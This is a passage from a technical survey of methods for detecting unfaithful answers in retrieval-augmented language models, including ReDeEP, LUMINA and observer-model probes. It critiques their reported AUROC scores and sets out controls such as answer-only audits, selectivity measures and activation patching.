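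ReDeEP's scores did poorly on this task, with AUROCs across three types of classifier of 0.59 to 0.67 for the 3B model and 0.54 to 0.61 for the 8B model. The four scores proposed by Dassen and colleagues reached 0.72 and 0.74 at best. ReDeEP's published formula for its context score includes only the retrieved text, although Dassen and colleagues object that the score covers the whole prompt. Their other objection, that the logit lens is unreliable in middle layers, is stronger and agrees with Belrose and colleagues' findings.

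The two results do not directly contradict each other, because they involve different kinds of token (citation numbers and names) and different measures (the length of an update and its effect on the predicted word). The data are also limited to 93 wrong citations for the smaller model and 107 for the larger, labelled by another language model. Still, a large feed-forward update cannot be a general sign that a model is not using its documents.

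### The same scores from a smaller model

*InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang et al., 2025) computed ReDeEP's chunk-level scores in Qwen3-0.6B, using questions from FinQA, a dataset about the financial reports of large American companies. Removing answers on which the automatic labellers disagreed left 1,852 answers with 7,799 labelled sentences. The model has 28 layers with 16 attention heads each, so each sentence had 448 context scores, one per head, and 28 parametric scores, one per layer. Feature selection kept 341 of these scores, which a support vector classifier used to predict whether the sentence was unfaithful.

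They report F1 rather than AUROC. In the table's "Self" column, Qwen3-0.6B also wrote the answers; in the other column, GPT-4.1 mini wrote them.

| Detector | F1, self | F1, GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on Qwen3-0.6B's scores | 74.7 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, asked for a verdict | 31.5 | 44.8 |
| GPT-5, asked for a verdict | 84.4 | 76.9 |

The small model's internal scores were much more useful than its verdict, as in the earlier experiments where a probe recovered an answer the model failed to give. But in both tests, more than a third of the classifier's warnings were false alarms.

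Like ReDeEP, Tan and colleagues found that late feed-forward blocks had higher parametric scores for unfaithful answers. They did not find ReDeEP's link between context scores and copying heads, so they used all heads. That part of ReDeEP's explanation may be specific to Llama models.

### How LUMINA estimates the use of context and memory

ReDeEP requires researchers to choose heads and layers for each model. *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) avoids this choice. It estimates how much the model uses the context by running the model twice on the same question and answer, once with the retrieved documents and once with random ones. If the model uses the retrieved documents, the two next-token predictions, P and Q, should differ.

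They measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, which takes the meaning of tokens into account:

D = Σ P(u)P(v)k(u, v) + Σ Q(u)Q(v)k(u, v) − 2 Σ P(u)Q(v)k(u, v)

The sums run over pairs of tokens u and v, in practice from the 100 likeliest. The similarity k(u, v) is ½(1 + cos) of the two tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent them in the model. When the probabilities sum to 1, the formula simplifies to

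D = ½ ‖m(P) − m(Q)‖²

where m(P) is the average of the tokens' embeddings, each scaled to length 1 and weighted by its probability under P.

Suppose "New" has a probability of 0.8 with the Space Needle document and 0.1 with a random one, and "Seattle" has the remaining probability in each case. If the cosine between their embeddings is 0.2, D is 0.7² × (1 − 0.2) = 0.39. For two near-synonyms with a cosine of 0.9, the same change in probability would give a D of only 0.05.

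At the next token, "York", D would be close to zero because both runs already contain "New". LUMINA averages over all tokens of an answer, which dilutes the evidence from the few tokens where the document changed the prediction.

For the use of internal knowledge, the method tracks how late the model settles on its prediction. Let p(ℓ) be the logit-lens probability at layer ℓ of the token that ranks first at the end, and H(ℓ) the entropy of the prediction at that layer. The information processing rate is

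R = Σ ℓ · (1 − min( p(ℓ)/p(L), 1 )) / Σ ( ℓ / H(ℓ) )

with both sums over layers 1 to L−1. Take an invented model with four layers, a final probability of 0.8 and an entropy of 2 at every earlier layer. If p is 0, 0.2 and 0.8 at layers 1 to 3, R is 2.5/3 = 0.83. If it is 0, 0 and 0.2, the model settles later and R is 5.25/3 = 1.75. The final score is

½ R − ½ D

averaged over the answer, with R scaled down when the answer's token was not the model's first choice.

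R is based on the idea that layers still changing the prediction are adding recalled knowledge, but they could also be processing the document. As an earlier section described, the answer appears at a later layer when the relevant text is in the middle of the prompt, even though the model takes the answer from the document wherever that text is. R also depends heavily on uncertainty. In the example, doubling the entropy at every layer doubles R.

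### Checking the estimates

ReDeEP's tests linked its scores to unfaithful answers but not to the actual use of documents or memory. Yeh and colleagues therefore derived four predictions that should hold if their estimates are valid:

- D is higher when the model has retrieved documents than when it has none.
- D is higher for summaries than for answers to questions.
- R is higher without documents than with them.
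- R is higher when the model turns records into prose than when it summarises.

All four predictions held for all four models tested, with p < 0.001. But the tests used more than 65,000 tokens, enough to make even a tiny average difference significant, and tokens from the same answer are not independent. The third prediction would also hold if R measured only uncertainty, since a model without documents is usually less sure of its answer. A stricter test would use knowledge conflicts like the Space Needle prompt, where the answer shows which source the model used, and check whether D and R identify that source for each answer.

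The table compares the AUROC of LUMINA, ReDeEP and a simple baseline that uses the average entropy of the model's predictions. HalluRAG is a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles.

| Model that wrote the answers | Dataset | Entropy | ReDeEP | LUMINA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | RAGTruth | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Llama2-13B | RAGTruth | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Llama3-8B | RAGTruth | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
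| Mistral-7B | RAGTruth | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Llama2-7B | HalluRAG | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Llama2-13B | HalluRAG | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B | HalluRAG | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

LUMINA's largest gains over ReDeEP are on HalluRAG, where entropy alone does almost as well as LUMINA for Llama2-7B. The published precision and recall also imply that the HalluRAG results rest on very few unfaithful answers, only about 10 of Mistral-7B's roughly 79 answers and about 20 of Llama2-7B's. An AUROC of 0.99 based on about 10 unfaithful answers could easily be lower in a larger test.

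Yeh and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify 100 of LUMINA's errors. GPT-5 attributed 64% of the missed unfaithful answers to summaries, where one invented detail is averaged with many faithful ones. It attributed 24% of the false alarms to poor documents. When the documents do not contain the answer, a reply that states this is faithful, but it depends little on the documents, so D is low.

### A linear probe in an observer model

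ReDeEP and LUMINA were designed to use the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a separate observer model, which processes a source text followed by a finished continuation without generating any text. A logistic regression on the observer's residual stream at the last token, usually a full stop, predicts whether the source supports the final sentence.

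The probe was tested on three datasets. Two consist of news articles with summaries, with 1,000 examples each from CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. A GPT-4.1 model wrote a supported sentence for some summaries and one with a made-up detail for others. The third, ContraTales, has 2,000 short stories whose last sentence either fits what came before or contradicts it, for example by having a bald character go for a haircut.

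| Dataset | Observer | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | Gemma-2-9B | 0.99 |
| XSum | Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 |
| ContraTales | Gemma-2-9B | 0.75 |
| ContraTales | Gemma-2-27B | 0.84 |

On the news data, the probe was 5 to 8 points better than Lookback Lens, a detector based on how much attention goes to the source. The contradictions in ContraTales are a harder and more convincing test than made-up details, which often introduce new names or numbers. Even so, a baseline that only measures word overlap scored 0.66 on ContraTales. Training Gemma-2-9B further on 1,000 correct stories, without any labels for contradictions, raised the probe's F1 from 0.75 to 0.89.

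O'Neill and colleagues also traced which blocks contributed to the probe's score at layer 10 of Gemma-2-9B. In all three datasets, the feed-forward blocks of layers 7 and 8 raised the score and the layer 9 feed-forward block lowered it. Attention heads showed no stable pattern. In this model, strong feed-forward activity accompanies unsupported text that the model did not write, so this activity cannot be a sign that the model recalled the text from memory.

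### Moving along the direction

The probe's weight vector w defines a direction in the residual stream. To find out whether it affects what a model writes, O'Neill and colleagues trained a probe at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B and then had the same model summarise news articles. At the start of each summary, they changed the state at that layer:

h′ = h + α · w / ‖w‖

They generated 128 summaries for each value of α between −60 and 60. GPT-4.1 judged whether each summary contained invented content, and a text-matching program checked them for repeated phrases.

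| α | Summaries with invented content | Summaries with repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 86% | under 5% |
| −60 | 35% | 84% |

The direction clearly influences the output, but as invented content decreased, the summaries also became severely repetitive. Repeating the same phrases leaves little room for invented content, so the lower rate does not imply that the model used the article better.

The researchers also ran a probe on a million passages of unrelated text. The lowest-scoring passages consistently contained repetition, such as quoted forum posts or formulaic religious language, so the direction may partly distinguish new text from repeated text. That would help detect made-up details in summaries, but whether text is repeated is a different property from whether the source supports it.

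### The writer's states and a reader's states

The hidden state that produces a token is one position before the state that processes it. Suppose the document places the Space Needle in New York, but the model answers "Seattle". The model produced "Seattle" from its state at the colon in "Answer:", so the contents of that state are evidence about how the answer arose. An observer model that reads the same text also has a state at the colon, but that state did not produce the answer, which another model or a person may have written.

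The mismatch can appear in the observer's hidden states only at "Seattle" or later. A probe there can detect that the answer and the document disagree, but it can't distinguish whether the writer recalled "Seattle" from its weights or copied it from another passage that the observer never received. If the document also contains "Seattle", there is no mismatch, whichever source the writer used.

Researchers usually obtain hidden states by feeding the stored answer back through a model, which is called teacher forcing. They rarely record the states during generation. Teacher forcing reproduces the original states, apart from small numerical differences, if the model and prompt are exactly the same. If researchers use a different model, they get that model's states as it processes the answer, rather than the states that produced it. Even in the original model, a probe at the end of a sentence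 may detect a mismatch that the model encoded only after generating the sentence.

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained logistic regressions to detect unfaithful answers from the states of four observer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used the 15,090 training answers in RAGTruth. The probe averages a middle layer's states over all tokens of the answer and reduces them to 512 principal components. AUROC on the test answers was 0.88 to 0.89. In a smaller comparison with only 5,000 of the training answers, averaging over the answer's tokens gave an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.80, while the last token before the answer gave 0.52, close to guessing. The last token does poorly because the causal mask prevents its state from depending on the answer. RAGTruth has answers by six models for each prompt, and an observer's state at that token is the same for all six.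 In the model that wrote the answer, that token is the final prompt position, where the answer begins.

Using an observer model removes the evidence about an answer's origin but reduces accuracy little, if at all. The table gives AUROC on RAGTruth answers from three models, with Qwen2.5-14B as the observer in the last column.

| Model that wrote the answers | LUMINA, writer's states | Grounding Probe, observer's states |
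|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.77 | 0.89 |

The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on thousands of labelled answers, while LUMINA needs no training. Rathmayr and colleagues claim no improvement over LUMINA because they take its 0.857 to be a result for GPT-4 and ChatGPT, but the LUMINA paper reports that figure for Llama2-13B.

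Their probe also does not depend on training data from any particular answer-writing model. Leaving one of the six models out of the training data changed AUROC by no more than about 0.02. Asking the observer models directly whether an answer was unsupported gave an AUROC of only 0.42 to 0.73, although this result comes from a single prompt.

*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) tested seven observers with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, combining 18 types of signal, including attention to the source, the size of feed-forward outputs and logit-lens predictions. All seven had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.84 on RAGTruth, so the smallest observer was nearly as good as the largest. The scores may be similar partly because some signals, such as word overlap and the output of a separate detector, do not depend on the observer, but detection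 relied mostly on attention to the source and its entropy.

Singh and colleagues describe hallucination in terms of how well the answer matches its source, which an observer model can measure. They also interpret strong feed-forward outputs as parametric memory, but in an observer these outputs can only reflect the observer's own memory, not that of the model that wrote the answer.

The same problem affects two of the earlier methods. InterpDetect worked as well on answers by GPT-4.1 mini as on Qwen3-0.6B's own. LUMINA stayed fairly accurate when it scored one model's answers from another model's hidden states, including answers by GPT-4. In these tests, R and D cannot measure what GPT-4 recalled or took from the document. A score can reach a high AUROC without access to the model that wrote the answer, so a high AUROC is no evidence that the score measures that model's use of its sources.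 Models trained on similar text may recall similar things, though, so scores from the observing model might still resemble scores from the model that wrote the answer.

If the hidden states of the model that wrote an answer held much additional evidence of unsupported content, classifiers should detect that content best from those states. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) tested this in *External Observers May See More Clearly* by training classifiers to find the exact token at which unsupported content begins. They trained the same types of classifier on the states of Mistral-7B, which had written the answers, and on those of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had only read them. The best classifier reached an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.242 with SmolLM2's states and 0.221 with Mistral-7B's, compared with 0.005 for guessing. With the two simplest classifiers, Mistral-7B's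 states did slightly better.

The test contained only 57 such tokens and used a single random seed, so it cannot show which states are more informative. Rathmayr and colleagues did not train their probe on a writer's own states either. Training it on the states of the open models in RAGTruth, with the same layers, tokens and training answers, would measure how much an observer misses.

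## Tests of whether these detectors read the document at all

A probe on an observer model's hidden states can detect unfaithful answers that another model wrote. The probe might not need the document, because invented answers can differ from faithful ones in their wording.

Many datasets pair each question with a correct answer and an invented one that a language model was prompted to write. Suppose the correct answers are short phrases from the documents, such as "New York", while the invented ones are full sentences in the style of a chatbot. Under teacher forcing, the hidden states at the answer tokens encode the wording of these ready-made answers, so a probe can learn to recognise the style of the invented ones. It would then score well on new examples from the same dataset even if every document were removed.

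### The answer-only audit

Magata and Shimomura, in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, a paper presented at ICML 2026, measured how much of a probe's score survives without the document. Their probes used logit-lens predictions and changes in the hidden states. They ran the model on three versions of each example:

- the answer alone
- the question and the answer
- the question, the document and the answer

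If the first version gives the same score as the third, the probe does not need the document on that dataset.

Two controls check the answer-only score. The first shuffles the labels, which breaks their link to the answers, so a score above chance on new examples would point to an error such as test data in the training set. The second, the hash-answer control, presumably replaces each answer with a hash, a meaningless string computed from the text that identifies the answer but removes its wording. Both controls indicated that the signal came from the natural sequence of answer tokens and not from simple leakage.

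The main result is for PHANTOM, a dataset of questions about long financial documents. Magata and Shimomura report AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the detector's threshold for flagging an answer is lowered. At each threshold, precision is the share of flagged answers that are invented, and recall is the share of invented answers that are flagged. AUPRC is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. If four answers, ranked from highest to lowest score, are invented, faithful, invented and faithful, precision is 1 at the first invented answer and 2/3 at the second, so the average is 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores about the share of invented answers in the data.

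With the question, document and answer, the probe on PHANTOM reached 0.97. The answer alone supplied 80.6% of the signal above the baseline:

share = ( AUPRC(answer only) − b ) / ( AUPRC(all three) − b )

where b is the score for guessing. Assume, for illustration, that half of the answers are invented, so b = 0.5. The answer-only score is then 0.5 + 0.806 × 0.47 = 0.88. If only a fifth were invented, it would be 0.82.

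The remaining 19.4% is a small share, but under the first assumption, adding the question and the document closes three quarters of the gap between 0.88 and a perfect score. The share is also a poor guide to how well a probe could do from the document if wording were no help. For example, an invented revenue figure might both contradict the financial report and appear in an unusual phrase. Either clue would be enough to flag it, but the calculation attributes the detection to the phrase.

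How well these detectors score from the answer alone depends on the dataset. When Gemini-2.5-flash wrote invented answers from the question, document and correct answer, the answer-only score nearly matched the score with the full input. On TruthfulQA, which has human-written answers and no documents, the answer alone was much less informative, and adding the question helped modestly.

Detectors can also use the question as a shortcut. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction* argues that part of their reported performance comes from the question alone and does not carry over to other domains. For example, a detector could learn that models often make mistakes about obscure people, without using anything about a particular answer.

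### Twenty-two detectors on six datasets

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (*PARALLAX*, 2026) looked for similar problems on a larger scale, with 22 detection methods, 12 models and six datasets. They describe four of the datasets as teacher-forced because the prompts contain ready-made correct and invented answers. They call the other two, HaluBench and RAGTruth, live-generated.

The paper's control is a word-overlap baseline without access to hidden states. It represents each answer by its word counts, gives rare words more weight, and computes a cosine similarity. The table compares the baseline's AUROC with that of two supervised probes on Llama-3.3-70B. SAPLMA (2023) is a logistic regression on one layer's state at the last token. DRIFT, the paper's own method, uses the differences between four upper layers, averaged over the answer.

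| Dataset | Word overlap | SAPLMA | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Legal | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | – | 0.46 | 0.47 |

The baseline's 0.98 on HaluEval does not show that wording alone reveals which answer is invented, because the baseline uses the correct answer, which a real detector lacks. The score shows only that invented and correct answers differ in wording. The published formula compares the invented answer with the reference answer, which gives one number per question and so cannot distinguish the two answers. The actual program presumably compares each answer with the reference. The answer-only audit tests more directly whether wording alone is enough.

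A second experiment on HaluEval is more convincing. When the model wrote its own answers, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Some of the drop may instead have occurred because a model's natural mistakes are harder to detect than deliberately written errors.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat the 0.91 on HaluBench as a genuine signal, and both probes averaged 0.88 across all 12 models. But a word-overlap baseline, which they describe as near chance on live-generated data, reached 0.77 on HaluBench. A DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.73 on HaluBench, higher than on any other dataset, including HaluEval itself. The two datasets may therefore share clues in the wording of their answers, which an answer-only test could check.

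### Near-chance scores on RAGTruth

In PARALLAX, Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method they tested scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, which they call an unsolved benchmark. These scores conflict with the 0.73 to 0.82 that Sun and colleagues report for ReDeEP and the 0.74 to 0.86 that Yeh and colleagues report for LUMINA, although PARALLAX tested neither method. It did test SAPLMA, which scored 0.46, compared with 0.70 to 0.80 in the ReDeEP paper.

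The stated range also leaves out two results in PARALLAX's table. A probe on the variance of hidden states across ten sampled answers scored 0.78, and a method called PRISM scored 0.39. All the RAGTruth results come from one model, Llama-3.3-70B.

The test set was small. The researchers used 500 answers and held out 20%, which leaves about 100, with roughly 31 in the smaller class and 69 in the larger. For a detector that guesses, the standard error of the AUROC is

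√( (m + n + 1) / (12 · m · n) ) = √( 101 / (12 · 31 · 69) ) ≈ 0.06

where m and n are the sizes of the two classes. Guessing would therefore score between about 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of such tests. A weak detector with a true AUROC of 0.60 could easily score 0.50. One with a true AUROC of 0.75 would almost never score below 0.57, so chance alone does not explain the gap.

The hidden states are also unsuitable for testing detection during live generation. RAGTruth's human labels apply only to its existing answers, which GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and three Llama 2 models wrote, so Llama-3.3-70B must have processed other models' text. This mismatch could hurt methods that estimate the writer's uncertainty, but it cannot explain why supervised probes failed, since the observer probes that Rathmayr and colleagues trained did well on the same dataset.

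The amount of training data is a more likely cause. Rathmayr and colleagues used 15,090 labelled answers. PARALLAX used 400, and DRIFT had to learn weights for 49,164 features from them. Even with 15,090 answers, Rathmayr and colleagues' probe on Qwen2.5-14B overfitted when it used all 5,120 dimensions with the default settings. Its AUROC was almost 1 on the training answers but 0.80 on the test answers. Reducing the states to 512 components, or penalising large weights more strongly, raised the test AUROC to about 0.9.

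*SIRIN* (2026), a toolkit for detecting unfaithful answers, reports AUROCs of 0.88 on RAGTruth's questions, 0.85 on its structured records and 0.83 on its summaries. The near-chance scores in PARALLAX are therefore evidence about that experiment's setup rather than about a limit on what hidden states can reveal.

### A rule based only on the type of task

High scores on RAGTruth can also have a trivial explanation. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (EMNLP Findings 2025), Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues noticed that the share of unfaithful answers depends heavily on the task. For Llama2-7B, it was 86% when the model turned records into prose, 52% when it answered questions and 46% when it wrote summaries.

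They tried a rule that flags every answer based on a record and no others. It needs neither the answer nor any hidden states. The AUROC of such a yes/no rule is

½ · (1 + share of unfaithful answers flagged − share of faithful answers flagged)

Given the rates above, if the three tasks were equally common, the rule would flag 47% of unfaithful answers and 12% of faithful ones, for an AUROC of 0.67. On the actual test set, the rule's AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.73 and 0.75 for the two versions of ReDeEP and 0.70 for SAPLMA.

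The table shows what happens to the first version of ReDeEP within each task.

| Model | Records | Questions | Summaries | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The combined score can exceed all three task scores because it also compares answers from different tasks. A detector that gives every record-based answer a high score gets most of those comparisons right. Hidden states make record-based answers easy to recognize because the records are in JSON, a format with many brackets and quotation marks. A logistic regression on Llama2-7B's last layer identified the JSON prompts with an AUROC of 1.0.

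This finding also narrows the gap between PARALLAX and earlier work. Dubanowska and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.75 for SAPLMA over all tasks, but 0.57 for questions and 0.60 for summaries. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe their RAGTruth sample as news and question answering. If they left out the records, SAPLMA would lose most of its advantage. A test of about 100 answers could then give 0.46 even if the true AUROC were just below 0.60.

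LUMINA may benefit from the same shortcut, because its estimate of internal knowledge is higher for record-based answers than for summaries. That difference alone would raise an AUROC computed across the combined tasks, and Yeh and colleagues do not report the tasks separately in their main results.

The observer probes do better on these tests. Rathmayr and colleagues report 0.86 to 0.88 for records, 0.86 to 0.87 for questions and 0.77 to 0.84 for summaries. They found that answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.71 on questions, but comparing only answers of similar length lowered their best probe's overall score from 0.894 to just 0.881. A probe could also score well by recognising which model wrote an answer, because 9% of GPT-4's answers were unfaithful, compared with 56% of Mistral-7B's. On each model's answers alone, the best probe still scored between 0.81 and 0.92.

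They acknowledge other correlates that they have not isolated, and the answer's wording could be one of them. Their probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval's questions without further training, but wording differences are especially strong in that dataset. On HaluEval's summaries, it reached only 0.64 to 0.70.

Other detectors transferred even less well. A logistic regression trained by Dubanowska and colleagues scored 0.80 on RAGTruth and 0.51 on SQuAD. ReDeEP's AUROC on Dolly, another dataset with supplied documents, was 0.50 with settings chosen for RAGTruth and 0.62 with settings chosen for Dolly.

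### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed because it is powerful enough to memorise the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model that predates today's large transformers. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence. Grammar cannot explain these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

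selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on parts of speech, but the neural network probe can learn almost any labelling of words, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

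Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Using the highest probe accuracy to locate document content could therefore point to the wrong layer.

In a control task, each word has a fixed random tag, so a probe that memorises the tag for "needle" will also get it right in new sentences. With shuffled labels, nothing the probe memorises helps it on new examples.

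Researchers have to adapt the control to whatever the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will lead to the right answer. States late in the chain succeed less often, so a probe could do well by detecting only position. The study therefore created controls by shuffling the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The same control could test whether a probe for a document's content detects only the document's place in the prompt.

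*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption behind control tasks, that only the probe itself can learn random labels. Its prompt-based probe got 74% of the random labels right, even though other tests had ranked it the most selective.

A control task would not expose a probe that relies on the wording of answers. The hidden states encode that wording, so the probe could be highly selective without using any information from the document.

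### Different prompts, different hidden states

Hidden states contain much more than the wording of the answer. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a decoder-only transformer almost surely maps different prompts to different states at the final position:

s ≠ s′ implies r(s) ≠ r(s′)

where r(s) is the last layer's state at the last token of prompt s. "Almost surely" means with probability one when the initial weights are random, and the result still holds after any finite number of steps of gradient descent, the usual training method.

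The proof treats the squared distance between r(s) and r(s′) as a function of the model's weights. A transformer's operations are smooth enough to make this function real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. The proof rules out the first case by constructing weights that make the distance between the two prompts nonzero, for example with an attention head that attends to the first token where they differ. Random weights have zero probability of falling in a set with no volume, and gradient descent does not move them into one.

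They also compared the states for 100,000 prompts pair by pair, about 5 billion pairs in all, and found no two identical in any model or layer they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last.

The proof assumes exact numbers, but computers round them. In Llama-3.1-8B, a hidden state consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, so it can hold at most 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits, so one state cannot distinguish all possible prompts of more than about 3,900 tokens. Most of those prompts are random strings, but real text is far more predictable, so two real prompts of that length need not share a state.

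Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt from the hidden states at all positions of one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens until the state matches. It keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position. It recovered every token of 100 20-token prompts from GPT-2 Small, averaging 28 seconds per prompt. Recovery from the final state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method for future work. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) uses a more practical standard, under which a model is invertible only if one can find a function that recovers the input.

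Because of the theorem, detecting the document's presence in a hidden state is a weak finding. Changing "New York" to "Portland" in the document, or merely adding a comma, will almost surely change the state at the colon after "Answer", and no experiment is needed to establish this. The causal mask still keeps the document from affecting positions before it, and the theorem does not imply that a linear probe or the model's own later layers can use the difference.

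Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a failed probe does not mean the information is missing, and by the same reasoning, a successful probe may mean very little. Hewitt and Liang had already pointed out that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a lossless representation. Even the output scores contain unnecessary detail. Fedzechkina and colleagues could recover the size and material of a sphere from the highest-scoring tokens when the question had mentioned only its colour.

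### Controls for a claim to have located context

A probe result is informative about a document's content only if simpler explanations fail. For the Space Needle prompt and others like it, these controls would test the main ones:

1. Train the probe again without the document, and then without the question as well. The difference between the full score and the score for question and answer measures what the document adds.
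2. Keep the answer and change the document. "New York" is faithful to a document that places the tower in New York and unfaithful to one that places it in Seattle. If every answer appears equally often with both labels, a classifier that gets only the answer has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.
3. Compare the probe with simple rules based on the task, the length of the answer and the model that wrote it, and report its score within each group.
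4. Test it on a different dataset, preferably one whose wrong answers have a different origin. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend this, as well as checking whether the detector handles negated statements and can mark the incorrect part of an answer.
5. Train the same kind of probe on a control task, and compare layers by selectivity as well as accuracy.
6. Put the question before the document and apply the probe to the question tokens. The causal mask keeps the document out of their states, so any score above chance must come from the question.
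7. Use activation patching to test whether the model uses the content. A state from a run with "Portland" in the document should change the answer to "Portland", while a random change of the same size should not.
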